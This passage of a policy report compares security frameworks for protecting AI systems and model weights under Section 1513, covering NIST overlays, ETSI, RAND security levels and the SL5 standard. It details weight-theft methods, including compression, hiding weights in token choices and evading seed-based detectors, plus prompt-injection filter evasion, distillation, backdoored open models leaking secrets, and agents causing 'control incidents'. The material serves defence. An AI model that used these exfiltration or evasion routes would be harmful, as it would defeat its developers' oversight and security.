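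The outline is also a small and unrepresentative sample. NIST lists 48 more controls that it may include but gives no draft text for them, and some could need new wording. It has asked reviewers whether the catalogue lacks any controls that AI requires. The outline assumes that the organization rates the system as moderate, which would hardly suit the systems that Section 1513 singles out. Most of those systems would probably be generative models, which NIST will cover in a later volume.

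The entry for the control on preventing exfiltration shows how much these assumptions matter. NIST applies the control only to deployment and maintenance, reasoning that data theft may do less harm during development and training. That is plausible for a model that predicts pump failures, but a thief who copied a highly capable model's weights from the machines that trained it would have the whole product, possibly months before its release. The department could keep the general control as it is but would need to apply it from the start of training.

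NIST planned to issue the first overlay as a public draft by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. Its project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft after the January outline. The department may therefore have to write its own explanations for generative models before NIST's are ready.

### Adding AI tasks to a development framework

NIST had already tried a slightly different approach for model development. Its Secure Software Development Framework lists general practices for software producers, each made up of several tasks. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a supplement that adapts the framework to AI. The supplement, known as SP 800-218A, belongs to the series of publications that Section 1513 directs DoD to draw on, and DoD already refers developers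 to it.

Booth and colleagues kept the general tasks, added notes to many of them and wrote some new ones. The first two of the framework's four groups, which cover preparing an organization and protecting its software, contain 20 tasks in the AI version:

| Treatment | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing task, no AI notes | 2 | Secure the computers that developers use |
| Existing task with AI notes | 15 | Store code so that only authorized people and tools can reach it; the notes extend this to models and weights |
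| New task | 3 | Protect model weights from unauthorized access and modification |

Two of the 15 existing tasks also have modified wording. A later group includes a practice, with its own tasks, for confirming the integrity of training data before use, so the new material goes beyond those three. Annotated tasks still clearly outnumber new ones in this part of the framework.

The three new tasks are only partly specific to AI. One is for developers to monitor how software behaves in their development environment and look for suspicious activity. It does not mention AI, and a company that writes radar software could follow it unchanged. For the other two, Booth and colleagues took the framework's existing protection of code against unauthorized access and modification and extended it to training data and model weights.

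This is close to what clause (a)(5)(C) seems to call for. Work on AI exposed a gap in the general framework, and at least one rule written to fill it suits all software. The department could likewise move such a rule into its general requirements, where it would protect other systems too.

The notes contain more AI-specific material. For example, Booth and colleagues recommend storing a model and its data separately from its reward model, which scores the model's answers during training. An attacker who altered the reward model could train bad behaviour into the main model without altering it directly. A general rule on separating sensitive components would permit this precaution, but few readers would think of it unless someone wrote it down.

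SP 800-218A covers only development, so it has no tasks for running a model in service. It also says organizations should adapt it to their own risks and not treat it as a checklist. NIST intends to map its practices to SP 800-53 controls in the overlay volume for AI developers. That volume could be the most useful in the series for Section 1513, because many of the assets the section protects are on developers' machines.

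### The British codes and the European standard

The United Kingdom has a similar arrangement without a large catalogue of controls. It publishes separate voluntary codes of practice on security, including one for companies that sell software and another for AI. A company that sells an AI product can follow both. The general code works somewhat like a baseline and the AI code like an overlay, although the AI code does not adjust the general code line by line.

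The AI code has since become the basis of a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. The standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 more detailed principles in the specification that preceded the standard.

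The ETSI standard is a freestanding document, but it relies heavily on ordinary security work. ETSI tells developers to follow secure supply-chain processes, keep an inventory of their assets and separate their development environments, but the standard does not explain how to do these things and often refers to a company's existing practices.

Other provisions respond to particular features of AI. ETSI assumes that developers who train on public data will discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where the data came from and how they obtained it, and recommends noting the web address and date of each item. These records do not prevent poisoning, but if someone later reports that a website contained poisoned data, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it. A general control on records of origin could serve the same purpose if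 an overlay explained which records to keep.

ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. This is compatible with the department's seemingly looser rule that a new model typically needs no new authorization, because the department still expects an assessment of the new model. The rule only avoids repeating the whole process for the unchanged servers.

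The ETSI standard is least helpful on theft. Its only provision that mentions weights requires developers to apply "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. A defence contractor could not tell from this whether encryption was enough or whether the weights had to stay on an isolated network. The SP 800-53 controls are more precise, so the department has good reason to use the ETSI standard as a list of topics and take the requirements from its own catalogue.

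ETSI points to a companion document on how to evaluate AI systems against its standard. NIST's project has not so far done this, and NIST presents reusing its existing assessment guidelines as an advantage of overlays. Reuse saves effort, but NIST wrote those guidelines to check the original controls, so an assessor who follows them may not check what the overlay added.

### When an explanation takes the place of a safeguard

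The strongest reason to distrust overlays is that an expert can nearly always interpret an old control so that it seems to cover a new threat. The control then appears in the file as met even if no working safeguard exists, which hides a gap that would have been visible if the control were missing.

NIST's entry on unauthorized commands shows how this could happen. NIST advises organizations to check incoming data for system commands, much as they detect SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can defend well against SQL injection because a database can handle commands and data separately. The comparison is fair for a model that predicts equipment failures, since a temperature reading should be a number and the program can reject anything else.

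The same requirement would not be fair for a language model, which receives its instructions and its data in the same ordinary language. Booth and colleagues identify this mixing of code and data as a challenge particular to AI. If a report contains the sentence "disregard the earlier figures", it could be an author's honest correction or an attempt at prompt injection, and the grammar does not show which. A contractor could satisfy an assessor by installing a filter for known attack phrases, but an attacker could get past it by rewording the sentence. NIST has not proposed this requirement for generative models, but a drafter in a hurry could easily copy the text across.

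The department's guide is open to the same criticism. It lists 23 threats to systems in use, including model extraction and evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that a model will misjudge. It gives the same general remedy for all 23, with measures such as configuration control, identification, encryption and monitoring. Encryption does not stop an authorized user from submitting a misleading image. The guide also lists dozens of controls but does not link them to individual threats, so a reader cannot see which threats lack an effective control. NIST's outline is better in this respect because each entry lists the attacks it addresses.

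Supporters of overlays can answer that a careful method includes checking for such gaps. Pillitteri and Vassilev include a step in which an organization identifies the AI risks that its existing controls do not address. Booth and colleagues tell developers to document the parts of a model that secure development practices do not cover. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply the controls.

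They can also point out that a separate AI rulebook would not remove the problem. A rule requiring contractors to prevent prompt injection would be more direct than a reinterpreted control, but it would not give them a way to do so. They would still have to choose between using an imperfect filter and admitting that they could not comply.

The second answer is convincing, but the first is only partly so. The gap analysis compares the controls an AI system needs with those the organization has. If "input validation" appears on both lists, the comparison shows a match, even if the validation was built for web forms and does not work for a language model. Someone has to test whether the control works on the model, and the overlay has to describe that test.

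The department could therefore require every AI explanation to come with a test that a model can fail. For the control on inputs, testers might try a set number of new prompt injections and report how many succeeded. Where no one knows a reliable safeguard, the department should say so in the overlay, and the assessor should record an open weakness instead of marking the control as met. Under the department's process, owners already list unresolved weaknesses in a plan of action, and the official can authorize the system with conditions, for example by letting a model summarize outside documents but not send messages or change files.

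## The view that the most capable systems need a dedicated standard

Supporters of the third view argue that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal or sabotage a leading AI model, and that baselines for ordinary government and business systems are not designed for such an opponent. They want a separate and much higher level of protection for the few models that would attract that effort, with preparation starting years before anyone needs that protection.

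The possible loss is also unusually large. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes a fortune in data, chips and research to develop, and a thief could use a stolen copy without the developer's restrictions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national AI security programme, Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not fall in the meantime. A company that spent heavily on security when its competitors did not would also risk falling behind them. These are good reasons for the government to impose requirements, but they do not show that the requirements must be specific to AI, because the maker of a widely used operating system has much the same incentives.

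### Five levels, each defined by an attacker

The idea of a dedicated level of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by RAND, a US research organization. The researchers interviewed 32 specialists, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop.

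RAND also described a benchmark for each level, an estimate of the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a system at SL5 has all the measures of the four levels below it. They also draw on general standards, including FedRAMP High, the strictest set of requirements in the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a general standard in the benchmark | Independent layers of security |
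|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | The first level of CISA's model for "zero trust" networks, which verify every request for access | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | SP 800-171 and, in future, CMMC Level 3 | 2 |
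| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | FedRAMP High | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

RAND's ranking of CMMC is a problem for anyone who hopes to extend the scheme to the most capable models. RAND places CMMC's highest level among the measures for stopping criminals and insiders, two levels below SL5, which is meant to stop the most determined states. A contractor could therefore pass the department's toughest CMMC assessment and still be far from SL5.

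The levels also offer a way to interpret the "similar to" standard in Section 1513. If "similar to" means protecting against the same attacker, the department needs a description of that attacker and an estimate of what would stop it, and RAND provides a version of both.

RAND considered only the theft of model weights. Five of the 38 attack methods it lists are specific to AI, while the others, such as bribery, stolen passwords and tampered equipment, threaten any valuable secret. This seems to favour general rules, but the list leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. RAND's findings more directly support the claim about attackers. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals would have little reason to defend against them.

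The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. It also said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so the department could not simply copy them into a contract.

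RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the same approach to research methods, which Section 1513 also covers. It lists 44 ways to obtain them and proposes a separate set of five security levels. Methods are harder to isolate than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### From a security level to a standard

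Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began to turn RAND's top security level into detailed controls in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The contributors know how AI companies work, but some work for companies that would have to follow the standard. The first version, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft.

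The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and techniques well ahead of public knowledge. It is meant mainly for an AI company close to fully automating its own research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily cut the model off from the internet.

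The design has two nested zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network, although encrypted lines can link its sites. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", isolated networks for the computers that handle the weights directly, such as those that train or run the model. Only code that developers have tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave.

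Suppose a model in an enclave designs an experiment and writes a program to carry it out. Nobody has fully reviewed the program, so it runs in the outer zone, on a confined machine with few privileges. Even if the program is malicious, it has no direct access to the weights. Researchers can try many such programs quickly, and only code that must run beside the weights has to go through the slow process of testing and signing.

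This separation makes some work much harder. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and enclaves in different places cannot connect directly. Staff would have to use encrypted disks or other physical media for any transfer above the data limit. That could rule out training one model across several sites, which requires frequent exchanges of large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day by physical delivery, but they call this speculative. They also leave open whether long-distance encrypted links could be made safe enough instead.

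### What has to start years ahead

The draft's 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare, because a company could not add them quickly in an emergency. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Buildings are one reason for the early start. The SL5 Network must be in rooms built to the intelligence agencies' rules for protecting their most sensitive secrets. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Pairs of interlocking doors at the entrances prevent anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person.

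Developing secure chips takes just as long. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models, to protect their memory even when an attacker controls the computer they are attached to. Manufacturers have to design this protection into the chip, so AI companies must request it years before delivery. Current products do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the attached computer's processor for some of the protection, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks on the chip.

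Staff vetting may be the hardest part for a private company. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and uses a background questionnaire modelled on the government's. Companies repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt private vetting is enough against a foreign intelligence service, and suggest companies may need the government's help.

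The schedule is ambitious. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, predicts that on the present course companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### How much of the standard is specific to AI

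The draft takes all its requirements from existing NIST documents, so it is less separate from the general rules than the phrase "dedicated standard" suggests. It has 43 controls from ten families. Forty-two repeat the text of SP 800-53, and the other, on keeping an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. Everything new is in the parameters and added guidance, which fall into five groups.

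| What the parameters and guidance do | Controls | Examples | Degree of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply NIST's existing supply-chain guidance | 9 | Detecting counterfeit parts; reviewing suppliers | Shared |
| Tighten a general control for a stronger attacker | 14 | Approval by two people; staff vetting; encryption devices from two manufacturers | Could be shared by all systems that face this attacker |
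| Specify protections for AI chips | 11 | Checking a chip's start-up software; closing its memory to the attached computer | Tailored |
| Isolate the systems that handle weights | 4 | Signed code only; limits on outgoing data | Tailored |
| Screen incoming data for attacks on models | 5 | Looking for poisoned training data and jailbreaks | AI-specific component |

A few controls could go in more than one group. For example, the control on encrypting data in transit covers links between AI chips and links between buildings, and only the first relates to AI. But moving them would not change the overall pattern.

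Of the 43 controls, 23 could protect any system that faced the same attacker. The guidance for several of these refers to AI models, but a drafter could substitute a general term such as "designated assets". The number of general controls is good evidence that the design Congress asked for in clause (a)(5)(C) is feasible, because Thiergart and colleagues were writing only for AI and did not have to make their controls general. The finished standard would probably contain an even larger share of general controls, since they expect it to include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

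The 15 tailored controls apply established principles, such as isolating a valuable asset and checking a chip's start-up software, but someone has to work out how to apply them to a cluster of AI accelerators. The number of controls also doesn't show how much effort they require. A company could review its suppliers with its existing staff, whereas a new security feature in a chip depends on a manufacturer and takes years.

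The five controls on incoming data make sense only for a system with a trained model. One of them takes the control that normally calls for antivirus software and counts poisoned data and jailbreaks as "malicious code". Reinterpreting a control this way can hide a gap in an overlay, but Thiergart and colleagues state openly that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

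They therefore add steps that do not depend entirely on the detector. A company must hold outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. It must also record which version of the detector checked each item, so it can repeat the check when detectors improve. An assessor could confirm that the company had taken these steps, but not that the data was clean.

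### The rules for secret cloud data as a starting point

The project's earlier draft catalogue, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, started from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the department's standard for cloud companies that handle information classified as secret. IL6 combines FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information and some additions for defence. Where these conflict, the later item in that list takes precedence.

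IL6 was a sensible starting point because it uses SP 800-53 controls and applies to commercial companies that hold government secrets. Thiergart and colleagues give similar reasons for building their standard on SP 800-53. High-security organizations already use it, and an overlay shows them what SL5 would add.

The catalogue changed IL6's selection of controls and added new ones. It also offered optional overlays for companies that make further assumptions, for example that construction firms are untrustworthy or that an AI model might act as an insider threat. The 2026 standard is narrower. It has no new control text, and it leaves the detailed comparison with IL6 and any specific measures against disloyal models to later versions.

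The standard is stricter than the government's rules for classified information in some respects and looser in others. The rules for intelligence facilities require physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, while Thiergart and colleagues also require them for encrypted traffic from a weight enclave once it leaves the secure rooms. But they let a company's own security chief approve its buildings, accept private vetting in place of government clearances, and allow commercial encryption devices below the grade that the NSA certifies for government use.

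These looser rules are concessions to companies without access to government procedures. A defence contractor may not need the concessions, because the department can sponsor clearances, inspect buildings and supply better encryption. If the department adopted parts of the standard for Section 1513, it could keep the stricter provisions and replace the looser ones with its own procedures.

### Whether the rules for classified systems are enough

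A sceptic could argue that the department needs nothing beyond IL6 and its existing rules for top-secret systems. The government has defended secrets against foreign states for decades, so it could put the most capable models on classified networks under those rules.

Those rules do not always work. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. But these breaches also count against SL5, which borrows many of the same rules.

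Supporters of a dedicated standard mainly reply that the existing rules were not designed for large research clusters that change every day. A typical classified system runs a fairly stable set of approved programs. A frontier AI company connects thousands of accelerators, takes in huge amounts of outside data and constantly runs new code, some of it written by models. Reviewing every program in full before it ran would slow research severely, but skipping the review would let untested code run beside the weights. The two zones of the SL5 design are meant to avoid both problems.

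The hardware requirements differ as well. According to Thiergart and colleagues, CNSSI 1253 requires a check of the start-up process only on components that support one. An accelerator that doesn't support the check would therefore be exempt, whereas the SL5 standard calls for companies to order chips that do. Nevo claims more broadly that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

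This reply is convincing for companies that train models but less so for an office that only uses one. If the department installs a finished model on an IL6 cloud service to summarize intelligence reports, the software around the model might stay the same for months, and nobody would run experiments on it. The existing rules, with an overlay to explain them, might well be enough in that case.

The developer would still have its own copy of the weights on a research cluster, where IL6 would not normally apply. Section 1513 could apply there, because it covers firms that develop AI the department has acquired. The case for a dedicated standard is therefore strongest on the developer's premises. Nevo's plan for government-backed facilities also treats using and training models differently. It begins with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch, and proposes full-scale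 secure data centres only after the pilots have worked.

### What the White House has ordered

In June 2026, President Trump ordered work that could lead to an official standard of this kind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense Secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to complete two documents:

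- a joint strategy with guidance that sets baseline AI security practices for national security agencies;
- standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, including ways to verify that "high-security AI systems" meet their requirements and continue to do so.

The memorandum does not define "high-security AI systems", and Section 1513 does not define "highly capable" ones. The memorandum's phrase suggests that the White House expects some systems to need more than the baseline. But a test method is only a way to check a requirement, and someone still has to write the requirement. The Section 1513 framework could set the requirements for contractors.

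Other parts of the memorandum address needs that Thiergart and colleagues identified. One calls for a plan for advanced AI computing facilities with "high security requirements". Another orders agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff and protecting data centres. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's policies will appear in government contracts.

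Neither the baseline practices nor the test methods appear to be public as of early December 2026. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum required them only to submit both documents for review before publication. Parts of the test methods may also be classified.

On 20 October, the NSA (2026), with NIST, CISA and others, issued ten practices to help organizations detect, contain and report "control incidents" during AI testing. In these incidents, an agent does something significant that its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system. The practices are not a general baseline for keeping foreign states away from a model.

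The NSA's other public statements are closer to the middle view. Its page for the Super Intelligence Security Center describes AI security as an extension of existing practices for secure software development. That is the new name of the AI centre that the memorandum puts in charge of the partnerships. If the NSA takes the same approach to the baseline, the result will probably resemble NIST's overlays more than the SL5 standard. The department would then have to decide on any higher tier for contractors when it writes the Section 1513 framework.

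## Whether model weights can be protected like other secrets

The three views differ partly over how unusual model weights are. On a disk, the weights are an ordinary file, and the general controls on access, storage and copying apply. But once the model is running, they differ from most secrets that security officers protect.

| Property | Encryption key | Source code | Classified design file | Weights of a large model |
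|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | Under a kilobyte | Megabytes to gigabytes | Megabytes to gigabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes |
| When it must be readable | Whenever it signs or decrypts something, though special hardware can keep it hidden | When staff edit or build the program | When a cleared engineer opens it | The whole time the model is running |
| Machines that hold it | Usually a few | Many developers' computers | A few, on a classified network | Every group of servers that runs the model |
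| Value of a partial copy | Almost none, unless the thief can guess the rest | Often high, since one file can reveal a flaw | Often high, since one drawing can reveal a weakness | Probably low |

The size of model weights helps the defender, because a thief needs time to copy a terabyte, but the weights must be kept readable and sit on many machines, which helps the attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the servers running models do predictable work, which makes odd behaviour easier to notice, but that customers expect to send them a huge number of requests, which helps the attacker.

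### What encryption can and cannot do

Encryption at rest scrambles a file on a disk, so someone who steals the disk can't read the file without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data moving between machines. Both work on weights as they do on any other file, and the department could require them in the same words for all its software.

Standard encryption does not protect weights while the model is running. Some methods can calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a large model, so the server has to decrypt the weights and keep them in memory for as long as it answers requests, which may be months.

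Engineers solved the same problem for encryption keys with hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never release it. RAND recommends developing similar hardware for weights but warns that such advanced measures may take around five years. A key fits in one small device, whereas a large model may need many accelerators working together.

The closest existing technology is confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. In a typical arrangement:

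1. The chip records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The owner of the weights compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the owner sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read.

This can stop a cloud company's administrator, or an intruder who controls the server's operating system, from copying the weights out of memory. It does not help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker in, or if an authorized person misuses their access. The model's answers must also leave the protected area, and they can carry stolen data.

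The hardware also has gaps, including weak protection against physical attacks. Nevo wants the government to fund better confidential computing for AI, including protection against attackers who infer secrets from how long a calculation takes. RAND's experts still put confidential computing among the urgent priorities for AI companies, though they considered it harder to adopt than the others.

A general rule could require contractors to decrypt designated assets only on hardware verified to be running approved software. This rule would work for both weapons simulations and AI models. An explanatory note for AI would need to add that the rule covers accelerators and the links between them, because protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed.

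### How long a theft takes

Limiting outbound traffic helps protect model weights because their size makes them slow to copy out. The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte.

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
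| A 1-megabyte file of encryption keys | 0.008 seconds | 8 seconds |
| The 1-terabyte model | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

At the slower speed, a security team has 93 days to notice the theft of the model but only eight seconds to notice the theft of the keys. To make copying the key file take 93 days, the department would have to slow the connection to one bit per second, which would make the connection useless. Limiting connection speed can therefore be a very effective way to protect weights, even though it is worthless for protecting a small secret.

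Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day. A limit of one megabit per second would still allow that much text for about 360,000 people, if they spread their requests evenly. Images, video and AI agents that write large amounts of code would need much more bandwidth.

The limit has to apply to the combined output of all the machines that hold the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. If every server had its own allowance of 1 megabit per second, the attacker could copy the whole one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes.

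### Compression

A thief can also compress the file before sending it. Companies already compress models, but they need the compressed version to run quickly, while a thief can accept one that won't run until it has been repaired, which takes time and computing power.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry from a short list of patterns, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. This reduced the weights from 16 bits each to 1.15. They then repaired the model by training it further on about 0.01% as much data as its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

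The same compression would cut the time needed to steal the one-terabyte model, which starts at 8 bits per weight, from 93 days to 13 at 1 megabit per second. This is an extrapolation from a far smaller model, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received much less repair training. The researchers also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might compress to a tenth of a bit per weight, based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, but they did not test whether the model still worked.

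Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a company that compresses its model's answers can set a tighter limit without cutting off customers. It suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would send it questions with very short answers and write the full response for the user.

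### Weights hidden in the model's answers

An attacker who controls the server can hide data in the model's answers, which even a tight limit on outgoing data has to let through. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one partly at random from several likely candidates. A compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The text would read normally, and an accomplice with a customer account could collect it.

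Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take with a simple formula:

time in days = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (output per user per day × accounts the thief controls × share of output that can carry hidden data)

Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output. Their figures give these times:

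| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft each day, a thief limited to text has about a 0.25% chance of stealing the full weights undetected and an 83% chance of stealing the compressed ones. These figures are rough because the formula assumes the same daily chance of discovery however fast the thief works, and because compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size would probably damage the model noticeably. Still, the formula shows that a service that sends out only text is much easier to defend than one that also sends images.

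Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect the hidden data. A computer's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. If the company records the seed, a separate trusted computer can repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have chosen. Checking takes less computation than writing the answer because the trusted computer can process the finished text in one pass, and it only needs to check a random sample.

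The two computers sometimes produce different tokens even when neither has been tampered with, because rounding differences can tip a close choice. An attacker can hide data among these mismatches, but there are few of them. For a model with 30 billion weights, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the output's information could carry stolen data undetected, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. At about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation assumes that the attacker has not compromised the checking computer or the records, and has no other way to get the data out of the building.

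Turning this into a usable alarm is harder. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest alarm, which goes off at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. It missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed, and it went off for every stream of honest answers. A contractor therefore could not simply install the method and rely on it. The result does not refute the calculation by Rinberg and colleagues, because they left each company to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

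The newer method adds up weak evidence over many answers, and its designers set the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%. It caught the same attacker in every trial on four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could avoid detection for longer by altering only the closest choices. The method caught this attacker after a median of 85 answers on one model, but raised no alarm within 250 answers on another, where the attacker was sending 0.03 bits per token.

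At that rate, a thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to send a one-terabyte model, but only about 8,400 to send a standard 256-bit encryption key. The key would fit in about 30 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates could slow bulk theft of weights enough to protect them, but would not protect small secrets. A company should therefore keep encryption keys and customers' passwords off the servers that run its models wherever possible.

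### What AI companies do

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect its most capable model's weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. The company says many of the controls follow established practice elsewhere and that its programme draws on SP 800-53, but it singles out its limits on outbound traffic as more unusual and experimental.

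A later list, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, supports the case for sharing requirements. It contains ten notable controls, such as running only approved software on staff devices, making privileged users log in again every hour, and rejecting requests from unapproved network locations. Nine could protect a missile design unchanged. The tenth, a limit on outbound traffic, works only for large files.

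These measures fall short of what Section 1513 asks for at the top tier. Anthropic designed them to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a later report, says that such states are still excluded and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop them. Outsiders also cannot fully judge the ten controls because Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them.

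Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether its production answers came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun to digitally sign all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless fault. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

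Other companies have promised less, at least in the past. In 2025, Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for comparable models.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original but can still be useful. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse.

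Encryption does not prevent distillation, because the model's answers are meant to be read. A traffic limit does little either. In Anthropic's August report, a distillation attack counts as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the copy, according to ai.rud.is. If each transcript contained 40 kilobytes of text, 10,000 of them would total 400 megabytes, which would take less than an hour to send at 1 megabit per second.

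Developers can instead make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and has a smaller model rewrite some of the comments the model makes between steps of a task. Models that the company trained on the altered transcripts improved less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called these defences "not yet highly robust". Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions a case of illicit distillation that involved a model from its most capable class.

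General controls can help to a limited extent, by verifying customers' identities, limiting how much each account can request and looking for accounts that act together. But defining a suspicious pattern of prompts still requires text specific to AI. The department's own deployments are easier to protect. Anthropic's models for national security customers run on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance. A spy among those users could still collect answers, so the system's owner would need to watch for unusual volumes of requests. In February 2026, Anthropic said it did not monitor use of these models itself.

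### When the weights are public

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the department installs such a model unchanged, protecting its copy of the weights from theft achieves nothing, because a foreign government can download the same file. A rule requiring encryption and two-person approval for all weights would waste money on such models.

The department still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), researchers retrained five open-weight models to take short secrets from users' prompts and hide them in normal-looking text. If an office published a press release drafted by such a model, an attacker could read the secret hidden in it, even if the office ran the model on its own servers.

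Comparing the digital fingerprint of a public model's weights file with the publisher's would show whether someone had changed the file after release, but not whether the original was sound. Defence software and AI share this requirement. CNSSI 1253 rates confidentiality and integrity separately, so a public model could rate low for confidentiality but high for integrity.

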